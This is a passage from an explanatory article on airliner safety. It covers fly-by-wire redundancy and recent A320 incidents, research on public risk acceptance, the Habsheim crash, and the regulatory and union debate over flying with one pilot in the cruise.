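On the JetBlue flight, the actuators probably carried out a wrong command. Airbus designed the A320's self-checking computers to handle this kind of failure. If the switchover ended the pitch-down, the design worked, though too slowly to prevent injuries.

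On the Air India flight, replacing the computer would not have helped, because all the computers that can move the elevators depend on the same three hydraulic systems. Changing to a simpler control law would not have helped either, since direct law uses the same actuators. Even the mechanical backup needs hydraulic power to move the stabiliser. If the pressure really was lost, having four separately written programs and two types of computer gave no protection. The A380's electro-hydrostatic actuators, which have their own pumps, were designed for this situation.

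A false indication would also have defeated the same protections, because different computers would have received the same wrong information about their actuators and could all have stopped using them. Separate actuator power would help only if the computers still detected that it was available.

Airbus could withdraw L104 without knowing exactly what had happened, because mechanics could install an earlier version in about three hours. The hydraulic systems have no recent change to reverse, so until investigators find the common cause, airlines do not know which part to inspect or replace, or whether other aircraft have the same weakness.

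If Flight 2379 is the only such loss in the A320 family's roughly 328 million flight hours, the rate is about 3 × 10^-9 per hour, with a 95% upper bound of 1.4 × 10^-8. The figures are the same for the loss of elevator control at Tallinn, but the Air India crew had 36,000 feet in which to recover.

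## What pilots and passengers will accept

Pilots may object to flying an airliner, and passengers may prefer not to board it, even if it meets every regulatory limit on failures. Regulators derived those limits from accident records and engineering judgement, apparently without asking passengers. Public tolerance may still have influenced the limits indirectly, because regulators started from accident rates at which people were already willing to fly.

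### Starr's factor of 1,000

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to work out what risks people accept. He argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society finds an acceptable balance between benefit and risk by trial and error, so death statistics should reveal that balance without a survey. He plotted the estimated risk of death from several activities against their estimated benefit in dollars per person. Activities that people choose, such as skiing, followed a different curve from risks that they cannot easily avoid. Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

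Starr counted commercial aviation as an involuntary risk. Passengers choose to fly, but once on board they can do nothing to prevent a crash. If his ratio of acceptable voluntary risk to acceptable involuntary risk were right, it would justify much stricter limits for an airliner's computers than for those of an aircraft that its owner flies for pleasure.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. His involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. For the other three, the accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary activities, it rose with the power of 1.8. Curves this different cannot stay a fixed distance apart. If B is the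 benefit, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk changes in proportion to

B^1.8 / B^6 = B^−4.2.

If voluntary risks are 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones at one level of benefit, they are about 54 times greater at twice that benefit and no greater at about five times.

Starr's data points were also uncertain. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another method gave only about $100. They agreed that people's control over a risk and ability to avoid it seem to matter, but considered any numerical ratio speculative.

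They also objected that death statistics record the actual risk, not the risk people thought they were taking. This objection is especially strong for airliners. Someone who takes ten two-hour flights a year for 50 years spends 1,000 hours in the air. If system failures cause 10^-7 crashes per flight hour, that person's lifetime chance of being in one is 1 in 10,000. At 10^-9 per hour, it is 1 in a million. No passenger could tell from experience which rate applied, so their willingness to fly does not show which rate they would accept.

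The aviation limits did not come from Starr's work. British regulators were already basing their automatic-landing target on the accident record in the 1960s. Like Starr, they treated an existing level of risk as a guide to what was acceptable, but the FAA's derivation does not use his factor of 1,000.

### Asking people about risk directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. Two broad factors, dread and uncertainty, explained much of how risky an activity seemed. Dread was greatest for risks that could kill many people at once and that people feared at a gut level, while uncertainty was greatest for new and poorly understood risks.

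Fox-Glassman and Weber (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in August 2013. They discarded the answers of eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions. One group ranked the activities by risk and another by benefit, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the others relative to it. Both groups then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

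The factor in the table is how many times safer the activity would have to become to be acceptable. A factor below 1 means that it could be riskier and still be acceptable.

| Activity | Perceived risk | Factor, group that judged risks | Factor, group that judged benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| General aviation (mostly private flying) | 37 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
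| Railways | 35 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

On average, participants would have accepted airline flying 1.2 to 1.4 times as risky as they believed it to be. They wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer, although drivers have far more control than airline passengers. Lack of choice and control contributed to dread more strongly than in 1978. This supports Starr's general idea but not his number.

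The sample was small, and the question was about airline flying as a whole, not about computers. The participants were judging safety that strict standards had helped produce, so their answers do not show that they would have been content with looser ones. But there is no sign in the survey that the public was demanding stricter limits.

### The A320 and the crash at Habsheim

Some of the opposition to the A320 in France was about jobs. The aircraft needs two pilots, whereas many older airliners also carried a flight engineer. In December 1986 flight crew at the domestic airline Air Inter began a two-day walkout over the expected loss of about 220 jobs, and the airline cancelled 42 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

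Pilots also objected to the A320's envelope protection. In an older aircraft, a pilot facing a collision could pull as hard as necessary and risk damaging the airframe, but the A320's computers stopped the manoeuvre at a fixed limit.

On 26 June 1988, shortly after the A320 entered service, a newly delivered Air France A320 carrying 130 passengers and six crew crashed in front of an air show crowd at Habsheim, a small airfield near Mulhouse. The crew had planned a slow pass at 100 feet with the landing gear down, followed by a fast one. On the slow pass, the aircraft descended well below 100 feet and hit the trees beyond the runway, killing three passengers.

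The investigating commission blamed a combination of factors: the aircraft was flying lower than the surrounding obstacles, its speed was very low and falling, its engines were at idle, and the crew applied power too late. According to Aviation Safety Network, the commission added that if the crew did not mean to go below 100 feet, they might have missed the visual and spoken indications of their height.

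The captain, Michel Asseline, maintained that the engines had not responded properly when he called for power. *Case Study Air France 296*, on Code7700, a website for pilots, covers the arguments about the engines and the timing of the flight recorders, some of which come from a television programme. A jet engine takes several seconds to go from idle to full thrust, so an error of a few seconds in the recorded times could make a late command look like a slow engine, or the reverse.

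Neither argument is about redundancy or voting in the flight control computers. Envelope protection limited how far the captain could raise the nose, but the aircraft was already so slow that raising it further might have caused a stall. The crash is therefore weak evidence against fly-by-wire, even if the captain was right about the engines.

The French government's immediate response was also about air shows. In a written answer published by the French National Assembly, the transport minister said that a circular of 6 July 1988 had banned airliners from such events unless the head of the civil aviation authority granted an exception. The circular also reminded local officials that passengers were not allowed on flights outside the normal operating rules, a ban already set out in a 1984 order.

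### Why designers kept backups and overrides

Airbus's engineers explained the A320's mechanical backup as a way to keep flying while the crew restarted the computers, though it might look like a concession to nervous pilots or passengers. They did not need it for certification. They may also have hoped it would reassure the aircraft's first airline customers, but this is only inference.

The mechanical backup later helped everyone on board survive at Tallinn. On the A380, Airbus replaced the cables with an electrical backup, which suggests that it cared more about independence from the main computers than about keeping a mechanical link. Boeing also had a technical reason for giving the 777 a direct mode, which protects against an error in the program that all its flight computers share.

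Safety data are less useful for explaining why only some fly-by-wire jets let pilots override the computers. Regulators certified both the 777, whose pilots can push through the bank limit, and the A320, whose pilots cannot, so certification did not require either choice. Airbus's accident statistics combine all fly-by-wire jets, so they cannot show which choice is safer. An override might have helped the captain of Qantas Flight 72, but it also lets a pilot exceed a limit by mistake. Boeing and Airbus seem to have based their choices more on how much they trusted pilots and computers than on any measurement.

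### The proposal for one pilot in the cruise

Airline pilots are a form of redundancy. Either can take over from the other, and one flies while the other monitors, much like the two sides of an A320 computer. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On very long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting.

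Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could leave to sleep while the other flew alone. A later step might be a single pilot for the whole flight. Airlines were divided in 2023. Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with manufacturers, while the head of Air France said single-pilot flying was not a priority, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

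Airbus said its new technology would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better during the cruise. According to its opponents at the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), Airbus argues that planned sleep would reduce fatigue. The consultancy Baines Simmons surveyed 7,200 pilots in 32 countries for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, and 76% said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. More than half said they had flown when too tired to do so safely, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026).

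Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true share could be lower. The result can also support either side. Pilots who could sleep properly in a bunk might be more alert for the landing, but a pilot who dozes off while alone at the controls has nobody awake beside them.

### EASA's study of 2025

EASA commissioned a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, to study whether flying with one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as flying with two (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The group reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in realistic simulators. It tested sleep, fatigue and boredom in an A320 simulator, and normal flight and equipment failures in an A350 simulator. It then compared how one pilot and two pilots would deal with scenarios such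 as an engine failure or a security threat.

The experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. Pilots may already take a "controlled rest" during a normal flight, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

**Incapacitation.** The researchers put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around 10^-6. If this is a rate per flight hour, it is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. An incapacitated pilot need not mean a crash, because the autopilot can keep flying until the other pilot takes over. To keep the resulting crashes to 10^-9 per hour, this combination could fail no more than once in 1,000 cases:

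10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9.

An autopilot could probably do this in calm cruising flight, but the aircraft first has to detect that something is wrong. In an earlier simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The detection systems the researchers identified, which use cameras, heart-rate sensors and similar equipment, were slower and less accurate, and were especially weak when a pilot was only partly impaired. A colleague can notice sweating or strange decisions and ask what is wrong.

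People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier studies found can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, a pilot who had just woken was supposed to stay out of all actions and decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial, particularly if the captain had been the one resting.

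The A320 experiment found no measurable effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. These crews also handled an engine fire as well as crews whose rest had not been interrupted. But the experiment had few participants. The pilot who had been resting was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test a lone pilot who discovers a fire while the other is asleep.

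In one A350 scenario, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for all the checks that a second pilot makes. Pilots who check their own work may repeat their own misunderstanding, just as two copies of the same program repeat the same error.

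A lone pilot would have to stay at the controls for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. If the lone pilot could not wait, the only other pilot might still be half asleep when called to take over.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than showing that the proposal is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work. EASA also limited the conclusion to current cockpit designs. But since the manufacturers want to remove an existing protection, it is reasonable to expect them to prove that its replacement is as good.

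The study also gave limited support to the claimed benefits. It could not determine whether pilots would be less tired. It predicted no economic gain unless regulators also allowed crews to work longer, and it found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training.

### The unions' campaign and the position in late 2026

ALPA and other pilot organisations have campaigned since June 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". They argue that two pilots share the work in an emergency, catch each other's mistakes and can replace each other. ALPA lawyer Dave Semanchik rejects the fatigue argument, saying that countries with tired pilots should have "better fatigue and rest rules, not fewer pilots". *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for ALPA, reports that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters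 supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA also says it secured wording to keep federal money from being used to promote smaller airline crews.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign in December 2026 with cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the proposal as cost-cutting that would put passengers at grave risk. The unions have an interest in preserving jobs and the manufacturers in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate, but neither interest makes the safety arguments wrong.

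In January 2025, before the study appeared, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to show its benefits first on flights with two pilots. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, credits the delay to the unions' campaign. EASA says equal safety has not been shown, and the study supports that reason whether or not the campaign also had an effect.

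EASA again recommends that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. It first made this recommendation after a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and deliberately crashed an A320 in 2015. It relaxed the advice in 2016, leaving airlines to assess the risk themselves. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a safety bulletin of 18 May, restored the recommendation. It cites cases in which the only pilot in the cockpit became incapacitated, which can leave an aircraft unmonitored for a long time "even with modern avionics".

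The recommendation is not binding, and it does not imply that the second person must be a pilot, since a flight attendant may fill the role by opening the door and raising the alarm. But if EASA considers a few minutes alone risky enough for such a precaution, manufacturers will need strong evidence to justify leaving a pilot alone for two hours.

In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed a single pilot to fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets, about 1,250 aircraft in all, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The same month, developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne, and EASA is preparing more specific requirements for them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

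### What passengers' answers can show

Both sides need passengers to accept the outcome, and the unions say passengers will not accept a single pilot. Ambrosi said of the second pilot, "Passengers didn't sign up to lose that, and they won't accept it." ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* states that travellers "overwhelmingly want two pilots", but gives no survey figures, sample or question.

The claim is plausible, since a second pilot costs a survey respondent nothing. But people who prefer two pilots would not necessarily refuse to fly with one. To test this, researchers would have to tell respondents that the other pilot is asleep on board, describe what the automation can do, and offer a cheaper ticket or a more convenient flight. Even then, people might not do what they say. Their ticket purchases do not reveal an informed choice either, because passengers rarely know how many pilots are in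 the cockpit, and they already fly with one alone at the controls during toilet breaks.

Bookings after a grounding do not clearly show whether passengers accept the risk of flying on that aircraft type. A grounding removes seats from sale and moves passengers to other aircraft, so a fall in bookings could reflect a lack of flights as much as fear. If bookings recover, passengers may trust the repair, or they may not know which type they will be flying on.

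Regulators' actions also do not clearly show whether the public judges a computer's mistakes more harshly than a pilot's. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes, and in 2025 they ordered computer changes on thousands of A320s after one upset with minor injuries. A single pilot's mistake rarely leads to action on that scale. However, there is a technical reason to treat the two differently, because a pilot's mistake endangers one flight, while a design error may be present in every aircraft of the type.

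Politicians responded to the MAX crashes by changing how the FAA checks manufacturers' assumptions, and many have since supported the two-pilot rule. There is documented evidence that public concern or organised pressure influenced policy in these cases, but no comparable evidence that either influenced the 10^-9 limit.
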